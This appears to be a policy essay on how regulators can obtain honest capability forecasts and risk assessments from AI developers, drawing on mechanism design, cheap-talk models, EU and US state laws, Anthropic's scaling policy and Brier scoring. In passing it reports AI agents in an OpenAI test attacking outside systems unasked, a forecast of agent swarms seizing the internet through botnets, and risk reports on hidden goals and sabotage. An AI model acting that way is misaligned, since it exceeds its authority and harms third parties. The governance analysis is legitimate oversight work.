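# Getting honest forecasts of AI capability and risk from developers to regulators

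## Why a developer's forecast may mislead its regulator

Governments that want to regulate the most capable AI systems get much of their information from the companies that build them. These developers, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, test a model before anyone else can use it and see early how fast the next one is improving. Regulators want both capability forecasts and risk assessments from them. A capability forecast is a dated statement of what AI systems will be able to do, ideally with a probability. A risk assessment is a judgement of how likely a model is to contribute to a stated harm, given its safeguards. Developers gain or lose from what governments do with these judgements, so a regulator has to consider the terms on which it asks for them. Regulators of banks, utilities, polluters and airlines have faced similar problems for decades.

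Anthropic's reports from the autumn of 2026 illustrate the problem. The company's Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of safety rules it wrote for itself, contains several thresholds, which are levels of capability or risk at which a law or company policy requires some action. Anthropic meets one of them, roughly, when help from AI lets it make two years' worth of AI research progress in one year. In August it estimated that AI was speeding up its progress by less than a factor of 2. On November 9 it wrote that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". A day later, in a filing for its stock-market listing, it told investors that it had met the threshold because of what it expected from future models. Zinner (2026) compared the documents in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* and pointed out that both November statements can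 be true.

Outsiders can hardly check any of this. The nonprofit evaluator METR, which read a private version of the August report, agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low. But in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR said it was plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic then redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative.

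### Private information

AI developers hold a great deal of what economists call private information, meaning facts that one party to a dealing has and the other cannot observe. In *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) listed what a government would need to see: plans for current and coming training runs, results of internal safety tests, near misses, signs of dangerous capabilities, and cases where a company's own procedures failed. They argued that policymakers cannot assess a system's risks for themselves without this information, and that regulators have often been caught off guard. Early drafts of the EU's AI Act, for example, did not address general-purpose foundation models.

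*Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (Singh, Rodemann and colleagues, 2026) uses mechanism design, the branch of economics that studies how to write rules for people who know things the rule-maker does not, to explain why a regulator can't just ask a company for the truth. The regulator would like to treat each company according to its true condition, but a company that knows how its answer will affect its treatment may give whichever answer brings the better treatment. Checking the answer is also difficult, because demanding full access to the model runs into trade secrecy, and testing from outside leaves statistical noise, since a model that fails on one sample of test questions may pass on another.

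### Three kinds of statement

How much a regulator can do about a doubtful answer depends on what sort of statement the developer has made.

A claim about a present model, such as "Mythos 5.2 has not met the threshold," is true or false today, and anybody with access to the model and the company's records can start checking it now. The check may still be hard, because Anthropic's threshold compares the company's actual progress with the progress it would have made without AI help, which nobody has observed.

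A regulator has to wait to check a dated capability forecast. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published one in September 2026, soon after a swarm of AI agents in an OpenAI test attacked outside computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) worried that in 6 to 12 months such a swarm could be capable of taking over the whole internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. That means between March and September 2027. Even then, the forecast will be hard to check, because "could" gives no probability and no one will release a swarm to find out. To make the forecast checkable, someone would have to name a smaller test in advance and agree that its result counts.

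A regulator may never be able to check a developer's estimate of the probability of harm. *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* (Trent, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, was responding to a departing colleague's remark that AI builders believe it "could kill us all" when he put the chance above 10 percent within ten years. Ten years without such a disaster would barely distinguish his estimate from one of one in a thousand, because that outcome has a 90 percent chance under his lower bound and a 99.9 percent chance under the other estimate. A warning may also look wrong because it prompted the precautions that prevented the harm. A regulator can examine the reasoning behind the number: evidence that the safeguards work, the record of near misses, and the same forecaster's success in predicting smaller and more common harms.

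Developers do not always separate present facts from forecasts. Anthropic's November determination reads like a statement about the company's present state, but it rests on a forecast. Zinner noted that Anthropic did not say which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected from them, or when it expected that acceleration.

### Gains from understating and from overstating

Developers have incentives to understate a model's capabilities and risks. A developer that reports a model as below a threshold can release it on schedule, spend nothing on extra safeguards, and avoid creating a document that a plaintiff's lawyer could use later. According to IAPS's summary of *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, Kolt and colleagues expected developers to hold back information that might increase their legal exposure or damage their reputations.

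Developers can also gain from overstating capability or risk, though less directly. Investors and government buyers will pay more for a system they believe to be powerful. Strict rules can also help a market leader, because compliance costs that a rich company can easily afford may put a small rival out of business.

Commentators argued over this second set of motives in September 2026. Amodei's essay called for companies to improve AI capabilities more slowly, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk responded favourably. Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to list on the stock market. *OpenAI and Anthropic warn of AI risks while racing to IPO* (Stan, 2026) recounts that both companies had already published calls for a slowdown in June and, in the same fortnight, had released new flagship models and filed to go public.

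The critics objected to the warnings for different reasons. David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's science and technology council, dismissed them as fearmongering. Sarah Shoker, who once led OpenAI's geopolitics team, objected that talk of existential risk draws attention away from harms already happening, such as the use of AI in weapons. In *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story run by ABC News, experts and former government evaluators said the companies seemed to want public favour and a hand in setting their own safety rules. Trent called Amodei's "frontier" a word that "functions like a moat". Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, wanted regulation but did not want Anthropic and OpenAI to design it.

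Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepted that Amodei's concern might be genuine, but noted that Anthropic was winning the race it proposed to slow and was telling investors of a $30 trillion market. Karpf wrote in a summary of that article, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), that Amodei was very concerned, but not enough to delay the listing.

The companies' answers also addressed what they had sacrificed. An Anthropic spokesperson told the Associated Press that the company had been calling for regulation for years, and OpenAI's Liz Bourgeois said that OpenAI had recently paused training of its most advanced models. Amodei had written in the essay that Anthropic's warnings get it accused of hype and regulatory capture, and had committed the company to letting outside evaluators work inside it. In November he added that Anthropic had repeatedly given up revenue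 or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission (*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026)).

A warning that hurts the speaker is better evidence of sincerity than one that helps, and a training pause or a resident evaluator hurts a developer more than publishing an essay does. An outsider would still need to know how much revenue Anthropic gave up, and compared with what alternative. Even a sincere warning may be wrong. Amodei's essay rested partly on the claim that AI progress had sped up sharply since the summer. AP (2026) reported that METR, after seeing Anthropic's data, concluded that the company was developing its systems around twice as fast as a year earlier.

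Both biases can affect one company at almost the same time. In August, Anthropic's risk report put the acceleration below the level that would trigger new duties. About a month later, its chief executive told the public that AI was advancing "drastically faster". The two statements are compatible, but each leans in the direction a sceptic would expect, given its setting. A regulator therefore cannot apply the same correction to everything a developer reports.

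### Lies and lesser faults

A report can mislead in several ways without anyone lying. The distinctions matter because a remedy for one fault may do nothing about another.

A lie is a statement the speaker believes to be false. Penalties can deter lies as long as someone can later show what the speaker knew, so internal records are important.

Selective disclosure can mislead even when every sentence is true. Anthropic's public August report put the speed-up at "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reported that the private version gave a central estimate just below 2, which the company thought more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". Anthropic did tell the public that it was "less confident in this assessment" than before, according to SiliconANGLE. A penalty for false statements would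 not cover an omission like this one, but a reviewer who can read both versions can detect it.

A vaguely worded forecast cannot be proved wrong. Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", as Axios reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). The direction of the change is informative, but no later event could show that "low" was a mistake. Requiring numbers and dates would fix this. Thresholds also need fixed wording. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons once covered AI that can "significantly help" threat actors and now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The company reported that its models may give threat actors significant uplift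 but do not meet the new threshold. The new wording may well be a better test, but a regulator told only that the threshold was not met would not learn that the test had changed.

A penalty for lying does little to prevent motivated reasoning, because the forecaster sincerely believes the convenient answer. Karpf's complaint that Amodei cannot see the conflict between moral concern and self-interest is a charge of motivated reasoning. Giving the judgement to someone with no stake in it might help.

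A developer's forecast can also mislead because the developer is honestly mistaken. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and found that a survey on model use gave little information about the overall level of risk. The sample was small, the questions were coarse, and METR's own research had shown how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such surveys. Anthropic acknowledged in its November filings that it had previously failed to notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. Better measurement and a record of past mistakes address this kind of error. Heavy fines could make it worse by discouraging staff from writing down their guesses.

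### A worked example

Suppose a law requires a developer to delay a product if it forecasts at least a 30 percent chance that its next model will pass a certain hacking test this year. The delay would cost one developer $300 million. That developer privately believes the chance is 40 percent, but it reports 20 percent to avoid the delay.

Resolving a forecast means settling whether the event happened, by a rule fixed in advance. In this example, a named laboratory runs the test on December 31 and publishes a pass or a fail. Forecasts are calibrated when events happen about as often as their stated probabilities imply, so events given a 20 percent chance should happen about 20 percent of the time. If the developer reports 20 percent for fifty such events but correctly believes the chance of each is 40 percent, about twenty will happen instead of ten, and the regulator will notice. The regulator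 can conclude very little from a single forecast, because an event with a true 20 percent chance still happens one time in five.

The regulator could also fine a developer $1 billion if it reported less than 30 percent and the model then passes. A developer that believes the chance is 40 percent would expect to pay 0.4 × $1 billion, or $400 million, in fines if it reported less than 30 percent, so it does better to report honestly and bear the $300 million cost of delay. A developer that believes 20 percent expects to pay only $200 million in fines, which is less than the delay would cost, so it also does best to report honestly. The break-even point is 30 percent, because 0.3 × $1 billion equals the cost of delay. A scheme is incentive compatible when honest reporting is each participant's best strategy. This one is, but only for whether a developer's estimate is above or below 30 percent,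 since a developer has no reason to distinguish 40 percent from 90.

The scheme is also fragile. If delay really costs $600 million, the break-even point moves to 60 percent and the developer who believes 40 percent goes back to understating. It works only if the developer cannot rig the test and can pay what it owes. Even an honest company that believed 20 percent will owe a billion dollars one time in five, which a legislature may find hard to defend. Singh and colleagues cite a somewhat encouraging general result, the revelation principle: if any set of rules can produce the outcome a regulator wants, so can one under which the regulator asks directly and the developer does best by telling the truth, though such rules are hard to find.

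### Cheap talk and silence

If a developer risks neither a fine nor its reputation, its report is what economists call cheap talk, a statement that carries no penalty for the sender and that the listener cannot verify. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) analyzes how much information such talk can carry when an informed sender and an uninformed receiver want different things. In equilibrium, the sender in effect reveals only which interval the truth lies in.

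A simple version of their model shows why. Suppose an AI system's danger is equally likely to be any level from 0 to 100. The regulator wants safeguards exactly as strict as the danger, and the developer wants them 10 points laxer. If the regulator believed every report, a developer whose system was at 50 would report 40. The regulator would start adding 10, the developer would then start subtracting 20, and soon the regulator would learn nothing from exact numbers.

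Developers can still report honestly if they choose between only two words. Suppose developers say "low" below 70 and "high" above it. The regulator responds to "low" with a strictness of 35 and to "high" with 85, the middle of each range. A developer at exactly 70 wants a strictness of 60, which is 25 points from either response, so it has no preference between them. Developers below 70 prefer the response to "low" and those above 70 prefer the response to "high", so none of them gains by lying. If developers and the regulator disagree by *d* points, the dividing line is at 50 + 2*d*. When they disagree by 25 points, the line reaches 100, so every developer says "low" and the regulator learns nothing.

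"Low" covers 70 points of the scale and "high" only 30, so a regulator learns less from reassurance by a party that wants lax rules than from an admission by that party. The reverse is true of a party that profits from alarm, which is one reason the argument over Anthropic's motives matters to anyone interpreting its warnings. The model assumes that both sides know the size and direction of their disagreement and that they meet only once. AI regulators may not know the direction, but they meet the same few companies repeatedly.

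When a developer's facts can be verified, a regulator can learn from its silence. The paper *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts cheap talk with the approach that Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each began in 1981, in which the speaker can withhold information but cannot lie. Suppose ten developers have verified safety scores from 1 to 10, one at each score. If all stay silent, the regulator assumes each has the average score, 5.5, so those with 6 or more publish. The average among the other five is 3, so the developers with 4 and 5 publish too. The developer with 3 publishes next, then the one with 2, and the regulator can infer that the last developer scored 1.

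A regulator can easily be wrong to infer a poor score from a developer's silence. If some developers never ran the test, the regulator can't distinguish them from those that scored poorly and said nothing, so a company that fears the result has good reason not to test. Even a developer that scored well may stay silent if publishing has drawbacks unrelated to its score. Anthropic described its redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers", and an outsider cannot tell how much of the missing material fits that description. The regulator must also know what to ask for and be free to act on an inference from silence, which a court may not accept as evidence.

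No one can verify in December what a model will do the following autumn. But the forecasts a company has already made for its own use are documents with dates and numbers in them, and a regulator with the power to demand them could compare what the developer tells the government with what it tells its own staff. Zinner reported that "forecasts of metrics for future models" were among the material that Anthropic's redactions kept METR from sharing.

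## What laws and company policies ask developers to report

The EU's rules ask developers for forecasts with dates, but US rules do not. American states collect summaries of risk assessments, and the federal government wants early access to the models. Under their own policies, companies write long reports in which most risk judgements are words such as "low" or "unlikely".

Company policies came first, starting with Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. Other developers followed with their own frameworks. A year after Anthropic's policy, Kolt and colleagues published their reporting proposal, which intended the reports for government, industry and civil society. Part of what they proposed has since become law. Companies that sign the EU's code must now give the regulator some information about near misses and their plans for coming models. The American state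 laws require less, mainly reports on serious incidents and the risks of models that a company uses internally. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the research institute GovAI, describes the company frameworks as a foundation for the EU's AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. That probably explains why all three let developers write their own thresholds and then report against them.

### The EU's timeline estimates

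The AI Act places extra duties on companies that offer general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which in practice means the most capable ones. A company can sign the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) to help show that it meets those duties, though signing is not conclusive proof. The relevant promises are in the code's Safety and Security chapter, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues.

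Each signatory writes a Framework that explains how it manages systemic risks and sets out systemic risk tiers, which are levels of risk that a model may reach. The signatory chooses the tiers, but it must define them in terms of capabilities, make them measurable, and include at least one that the model has not reached.

Measure 1.1 of the Code also requires the Framework to contain, for each risk with tiers, "estimates of timelines when Signatories reasonably foresee that they will have a model" above the highest tier that any of their existing models has reached. Signatories may give a range of dates or a probability distribution. They may draw on forecasts pooled with other developers, and they must state their assumptions and uncertainties. Tiers are compulsory for four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of human control over AI; and harmful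 manipulation of people. For any other risk, a signatory may use different criteria if tiers are unsuitable, and it then does not have to give a timeline.

Suppose a developer defines three tiers of cyberattack capability, and its best model has reached the second. In January 2027 the developer writes that it foresees a third-tier model between July and December. If it has one in April, or still has none the following January, the range was wrong. How serious the mistake is depends on how confident the developer was, since a 50 percent range should miss half the time and a 90 percent range one time in ten. The developer could remove this ambiguity by giving a distribution, such as a 20 percent chance by June, 60 percent by December and 90 percent by the following June. The regulator could then compare each of those numbers with what happened.

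This wording lets a developer avoid committing itself by claiming that it does not "reasonably foresee" any date, or by giving a range so wide that nothing could fall outside it. The Code requires a justification, so the European AI Office, the part of the European Commission that receives the Frameworks, could object to a weak one, but it would have a harder time showing what the company really foresaw.

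The developer also decides when a model has reached a tier. "Have a model" seems to include an unreleased model, and the AI Office might not learn about one for months. The developer can also rewrite the tier after making its estimate. The Code requires a changelog with every update of the Framework, so the AI Office would see the new wording, but nobody has settled whether the old estimate would refer to the old tier or the new one.

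Samwald and colleagues also included a recital, an introductory statement of how to read the Code, under which information about future developments is "understood as subject to change". This makes it difficult to treat a missed date as a breach in itself. That may be sensible, because a developer that feared punishment for every honest mistake would give the vaguest forecasts it could. But it leaves the AI Office with no obvious response to a company whose forecasts are repeatedly wrong in the direction that suits it.

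Another clause could help. It requires signatories to leave a safety margin when they decide whether a risk is acceptable, and to consider the "historical accuracy of similar assessments" when they set that margin. A developer whose past timelines proved too late should therefore allow for that in its next decision. The Code does not require developers to send the AI Office a comparison of old estimates with later events, so an official who wanted one would have to keep the successive Frameworks and make the comparison.

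Signatories reassess their Frameworks at least once a year after releasing a model, and sooner if they have reason to think the Framework is inadequate. They give the AI Office unredacted access to the updated Framework within five business days of confirming an update. A year is a long time between forecasts when capabilities advance as fast as they did in 2026, although signatories have also promised to keep the information up to date during that time.

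### The EU's Model Reports

Signatories must also send the AI Office a Model Report, normally by the time the model goes on the market. In it, the developer describes the model, justifies the decision to release it, and gives its test results, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. The samples let an official see what the model did instead of relying on the score.

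The Model Report must also include estimates of the probability and severity of harm, but the Code lets signatories choose among many formats. They may rate a risk "moderate" or "critical", combine "probability: unlikely" with "impact: high", or give a percentage range for the probability and a range in euros for the damage. A company that wants to avoid being proved wrong can therefore use words instead of numbers.

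The part about the future is similarly loose. Developers describe at a high level the techniques they intend to use over the next six months, including any help from AI, and how their more advanced models "may differ" from current ones. A developer could write that its next model may be better at finding software flaws, which would turn out to be true of almost any next model.

In the Model Report, the developer must also list the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which its case for releasing the model would no longer hold. This list may be more useful than the report's more conspicuous items. Suppose a developer argues that its model is safe because filters stop people from getting help with biological weapons, and lists a reliable way around the filters as a condition that would defeat the argument. If someone then publishes such a method, the developer has to update its report. The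 developer does not estimate how likely each condition is, so the list is not a forecast. But the developer has named in advance the evidence that would count against its case, and an outsider may be able to see when that evidence arrives.

A signatory updates the reports on its most capable models at least every six months. It can skip an update if the model has not changed, if the company will release a more capable model within a month, or if the model qualifies as similarly safe to one the company has already assessed. The AI Office sees everything except what national security law forbids the company to share. Signatories publish summaries only where that is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they may remove sensitive commercial information. As a result, even if a developer gives the AI Office a careful probability distribution, other people may be unable to score it.

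The Commission could not fine providers for breaching these duties until August 2, 2026. Since then it has been able to demand information, evaluate models itself, restrict their sale, and fine a provider up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It might now treat a company's empty timeline as a failure to comply.

### California, New York and Illinois

California enacted SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025. Its heavier duties apply to large frontier developers, companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models above a set amount of computing power. Each must publish a framework that describes, among other things, its thresholds for dangerous capabilities and how it tests for them. According to a summary by the legislation tracker PolicyRisk, developers must review the framework every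 year and publish any material change within 30 days, with a short reason for it. When they release a model, they must also publish summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk.

The reporting duty most like a forecast covers models that a company uses internally, which may be months ahead of anything the public has. Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from such use, every three months or on another schedule they set out in writing. A catastrophic risk is roughly a "foreseeable and material" risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The statute sets no probability threshold for "material", so two developers could disagree about whether a one-in-a-thousand chance is material without either making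 a factual mistake.

Developers submit these summaries in confidence, and the bill exempts them from the state's public records law, according to the legislature's digest, which Plural Policy reproduces. Confidentiality should encourage candour, since competitors and plaintiffs' lawyers cannot get the summaries through a public records request. It also means that only state officials can compare one quarter's summary with the next, and the law does not require them to.

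Supporters of SB 53, such as Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) in *Trust but Verify*, explain it as a way to produce evidence for later policy. The state trusts companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, while government bodies gain some power to check the companies' claims. On that view, the quarterly summaries do not need to be forecasts, because they are meant to give legislators evidence to work with. But a legislator deciding how strict next year's law should be needs some idea of what next year's models will do. *Trust but Verify* lists "recursive self-improvement", in which AI takes over the work of improving AI, among the problems that California still has to address.

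New York's RAISE Act is close to a copy of the Californian law. The governor signed a first version in December 2025 and a negotiated replacement on March 27, 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The replacement takes effect on January 1, 2027. Large developers must publish a framework that explains how they define and assess thresholds, according to the new text reprinted in Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1421*. Section 1422 requires them to send summaries of internal-use risk assessments to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, the state's bank and insurance regulator. The summaries are again due every three months unless the developer asks for another reasonable schedule.

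Of the three state laws, New York's provides the clearest basis for requiring forecasts. The New York State Senate's *Section 1429 Rulemaking authority* (2026) allows the new office to consider additional reporting requirements if they would "facilitate safety and transparency". On a plain reading, the office could require dated capability forecasts without another statute. A developer might contest such a rule, and the section's examples concern incidents, plans and frameworks.

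Basing a duty to forecast on developers' own frameworks could discourage them from promising forecasts. Under section 1427, New York can fine a developer up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and failing to follow its own framework counts as a violation. A company that volunteered in its framework to publish quarterly forecasts would be legally obliged to publish them, so its lawyers would probably advise it to promise less.

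Illinois followed with SB 315, which Singer, Ziosi and colleagues say was inspired by California's law. Illinois went further than the other two states by requiring independent audits.

All of these regimes also collect reports of serious incidents. The deadline in California is 15 days after discovery, or sooner if someone is in imminent danger, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). The EU's deadlines range from two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for serious harm to health, property or the environment. These reports matter for forecasting because a regulator cannot check an estimate of how often something will go wrong without a count of how often it has. California's form provides little detail for this purpose. It records the nature and date of the incident and whether a frontier model was involved, whereas EU signatories must also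 supply a root cause analysis and any related pattern of near misses.

### Federal access

The federal government has concentrated on seeing models before release. A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework under which developers give the government early access to their top models. Officials may learn more about a finished model this way than from any summary, since they can run their own tests. But they learn little about the next model, and they get the information only shortly before the public gets the product.

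In October 2026 the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed that companies disclose how AI helps them build new models. These disclosures would describe current practice, so an inspector with access to company records could check them immediately. They would also give outsiders some of the information they need to make forecasts, because a developer whose AI does more of the research each quarter has a reason to expect faster progress.

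### Anthropic's policy

The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on July 8. It is voluntary, and Anthropic handles the specific requirements of laws such as SB 53 in separate documents. The policy commits Anthropic to publishing a company-wide risk assessment, called a Risk Report, every three to six months. Each report covers Anthropic's released models and any internal models that pose significantly greater risks than those in earlier reports. If Anthropic concludes between reports that a new internal model poses such risks, it must publish an analysis of the model within 30 days.

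Most of the judgements in these reports are expressed in words rather than numbers. When Anthropic introduced the reports in February 2026, it promised on its policy page that they would "quantify risk across all our deployed models". In Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August, the main claim about hidden dangerous goals is that severe and pervasive cases, which its testers had failed to find, are "very unlikely". Anthropic supports that with four narrower claims, two worded as "unlikely" and two as "somewhat unlikely". Several weak pieces of evidence can together make a strong case if they are independent enough, but without numbers a reader cannot check whether these do, or tell whether "very unlikely" means one in twenty or one in ten thousand. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), by Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, had used similar wording, describing a similar risk as "very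 low, but not fully negligible".

The policy does put a number in its threshold for automated AI research. Anthropic counts the threshold as met if it "observe[s] or expect[s]" progress at twice the normal rate, and if automation of research is plausibly a substantial cause. A footnote explains the arithmetic. Suppose that in a normal year a developer uses three times as much computing power and its algorithms become three times as efficient, for a combined factor of 9. Two such years make 9 × 9, or 81, so twice the normal rate means reaching 81 in a single year. The normal rate is the higher of what Anthropic would have expected without significant help from AI and the fastest progress it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models.

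The words "or expect" allow Anthropic to act before the evidence is complete, and it relied on them in November. They also turn the threshold into a forecast, but one that can't be scored, because the policy does not require Anthropic to give a date by which the doubling should appear or a probability that it will. In an amended prospectus on November 2, Anthropic gave neither. It told investors only that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, which would have been just as true if nothing had happened. The company made its determination eight days later, and Zinner found no separate announcement of it in the company's newsroom or on its policy page.

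Anthropic has also changed the threshold during the year. The February version referred to compressing two years of progress from the 2018–2024 period into one. In April the company clarified that it meant the progress of AI, not the productivity of researchers. In July it added that it would not consider the threshold crossed if overall progress were constant or slowing, even if AI were making that progress dramatically faster than it would otherwise be. The company acknowledged that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". These changes may all be improvements, but they make it unclear which definition applies to a forecast made in March that Anthropic would meet the threshold by December.

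An earlier version of Anthropic's policy, from October 2024, called for "informal estimates" of how further scaling and research would affect a model's performance on the company's tests. At the time, Anthropic admitted that it could not confidently predict how large a buffer to keep between its current models and a threshold, and wrote on its policy page that "in the future, quantitative predictions may become necessary". Two years later, the required contents of a Risk Report include no estimate of future capabilities. The item headed "Looking forward" covers plans for monitoring and reducing risk.

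The same list has a section on past reports, where Anthropic must discuss changes in its safety practices, decisions to use models internally between reports, and any safety goals it missed. Anthropic does not have to assess whether its earlier risk estimates were right. If it rates a risk "low" in one report and "moderate" in the next, the policy does not require it to work out whether the risk rose or the first estimate was wrong.

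### Goals with dates

Anthropic makes predictions with deadlines in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals for its own safety work. The company says the goals are less than firm commitments, but promises to grade its progress openly. It also says it will try not to weaken a goal merely because it cannot reach it.

One goal Anthropic set on February 19, 2026, was to find ways around its own safeguards against chemical and biological weapons at least as well as the combined outside participants in its bug bounty programme, which pays people who report flaws. Anthropic set a target date of January 1, 2027, and expressed "moderate confidence" in the goal. The test was a report comparing the internal findings with the bounty findings. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), the company completed the goal on October 6, after comparing an automated system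 with bounties that ran from April to September.

This is close to a forecast that an outsider could grade, and all it lacks is a numerical confidence level. If Anthropic gave one for each goal, readers could check the company's calibration against its archive of completed and modified goals.

Roadmap goals differ from capability forecasts, however, because Anthropic can meet a goal by assigning more staff to it and judges in its own report whether it succeeded. A good record on such goals is evidence that a company plans well. It does not show that the company can predict what its next model will be able to do, which is more important for a regulator worried about surprises to know.

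### Redaction and review at Anthropic

The public can assess only the parts of a report that are published. Anthropic's policy allows it to remove material from the public Risk Report for legal reasons, to protect intellectual property, to keep dangerous information from spreading, or for privacy. Since July, the policy has required Anthropic to disclose that each redaction exists and to try to give a brief reason. At least 200 employees see the full report.

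Outside reviewers receive a version of the report with only legally necessary redactions. Anthropic asks them to publish their comments within 30 days, including on whether the redactions were reasonable. This full external review is compulsory only if the report covers a "highly capable" model, one that crosses the threshold for automated AI research, and the public version omits so much that a reader could not meaningfully judge the conclusions. Anthropic's chief executive, Responsible Scaling Officer, board and Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body with a role in the company's governance, decide whether the public version omits that much. The trust can also request a review at any time.

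The first condition is hard to apply to Anthropic's November finding, because the finding is based on future models, which no Risk Report could yet cover. Read literally, the rule might not yet require a review, just when the company's forecasts matter most. Anthropic separately plans to have at least one outside party review its Risk Reports once it has met the threshold, and it has already used outside reviewers when it was not required to.

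### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI and Google DeepMind also organize their policies around thresholds. In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI set two levels, High and Critical, for each kind of risk it tracks. One way to reach the Critical level for AI self-improvement is to achieve a generation's worth of model improvement in one-fifth of the time it took in 2024, and to sustain that pace for several months. That pace is much faster than Anthropic's doubling, so Anthropic could report that its self-improvement threshold had been crossed while OpenAI reported that its own had not, even if the two companies agreed on every fact.

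The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses Critical Capability Levels. The company runs early warning tests meant to raise an alert before a model reaches one of these levels. Setting the alert threshold requires estimating how much a model may improve before the next round of testing, which is a kind of forecast. Neither company's policy commits it to publishing a date by which it expects to reach a level, or a probability of reaching one.

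### Which answers could turn out wrong

The table sets the main duties side by side. The last column concerns whether later events could show the developer's answer to be mistaken.

| Duty | What the developer provides | How often | Who receives it | Could it turn out wrong? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code: tier timelines | Dates or probabilities for exceeding the highest tier reached so far | At least yearly review | AI Office, unredacted | Yes, if the range is narrow enough and the tier stays fixed |
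| EU Code: Model Report | Test results, risk estimates, general plans for six months | By release, then every six months for top models, with exceptions | AI Office; sometimes a public summary | Test results can be checked; risk estimates may be words only |
| California SB 53 | Summaries of risk assessments for internal use | Every three months or on another schedule | Office of Emergency Services, in confidence | Rarely; no date or probability required |
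| New York RAISE Act | Summaries of risk assessments for internal use | Every three months or on another schedule, from 2027 | Office in the Department of Financial Services | Rarely, unless the office adds requirements |
| US federal framework | Access to the model | Before release | Federal government | No forecast involved |
| Anthropic Risk Report | Judgements of risk, mostly in words | Every three to six months | Public, with redactions; reviewers see more | Threshold findings perhaps; "low" cannot |
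| Anthropic Roadmap | Dated goals for safety work | When the company sets or changes a goal | Public, with redactions | Yes, though Anthropic is the judge |
| OpenAI and Google DeepMind policies | Whether a model has reached a level | Around testing and release | Company leaders, with some public reporting | Checkable in the present; no dated forecast |

Only two of these eight duties are designed to produce a dated statement about the future that could turn out false, and one of them concerns a company's own safety projects. The other, the EU's timelines, is the only required forecast of capability. A developer may volunteer more under any of the other headings, for instance by putting percentages in a Model Report, but it would risk embarrassment that its competitors can avoid.

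The AI Office could improve the answers without changing the Code. It could encourage signatories to give probability distributions instead of bare ranges, and to agree that each estimate refers to the tier as it was worded on the day they made the estimate. The office would still have few forecasts. If five developers each gave timelines for the four compulsory risks once a year, it would receive twenty forecasts a year, and some would take years to resolve.

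## How forecasts are scored against outcomes

A regulator that has collected dated probabilities still needs a way to grade them. The usual method is the Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts. Forecasters have since used it in business and many other fields (Petropoulos, Apiletti and colleagues, *Forecasting*, 2020).

### The Brier score

The Brier score is (*r* − *o*)², where *r* is the reported probability and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A lower score is better. A developer that gave an event a 20 percent probability scores (0.2 − 1)², or 0.64, if the event happened and 0.04 if it did not.

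Now suppose the developer privately believes the probability is *p*. It expects to score (1 − *r*)² with probability *p*, and *r*² with probability 1 − *p*. Its expected score is therefore

*p*(1 − *r*)² + (1 − *p*)*r*² = *r*² − 2*pr* + *p* = (*r* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*).

The developer controls only the term (*r* − *p*)², which is zero when it reports its true belief and positive otherwise. The other term, *p*(1 − *p*), reflects how uncertain the event is. The developer therefore does best on average by setting *r* equal to *p*, which makes the formula a proper scoring rule. A misreport worsens its average score by exactly (*r* − *p*)².

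The developer in the earlier example believed 40 percent and reported 20 percent. It would expect a score of 0.4 × 0.64 + 0.6 × 0.04 = 0.28. An honest report would give 0.4 × 0.36 + 0.6 × 0.16 = 0.24. The difference is 0.04, or 0.2².

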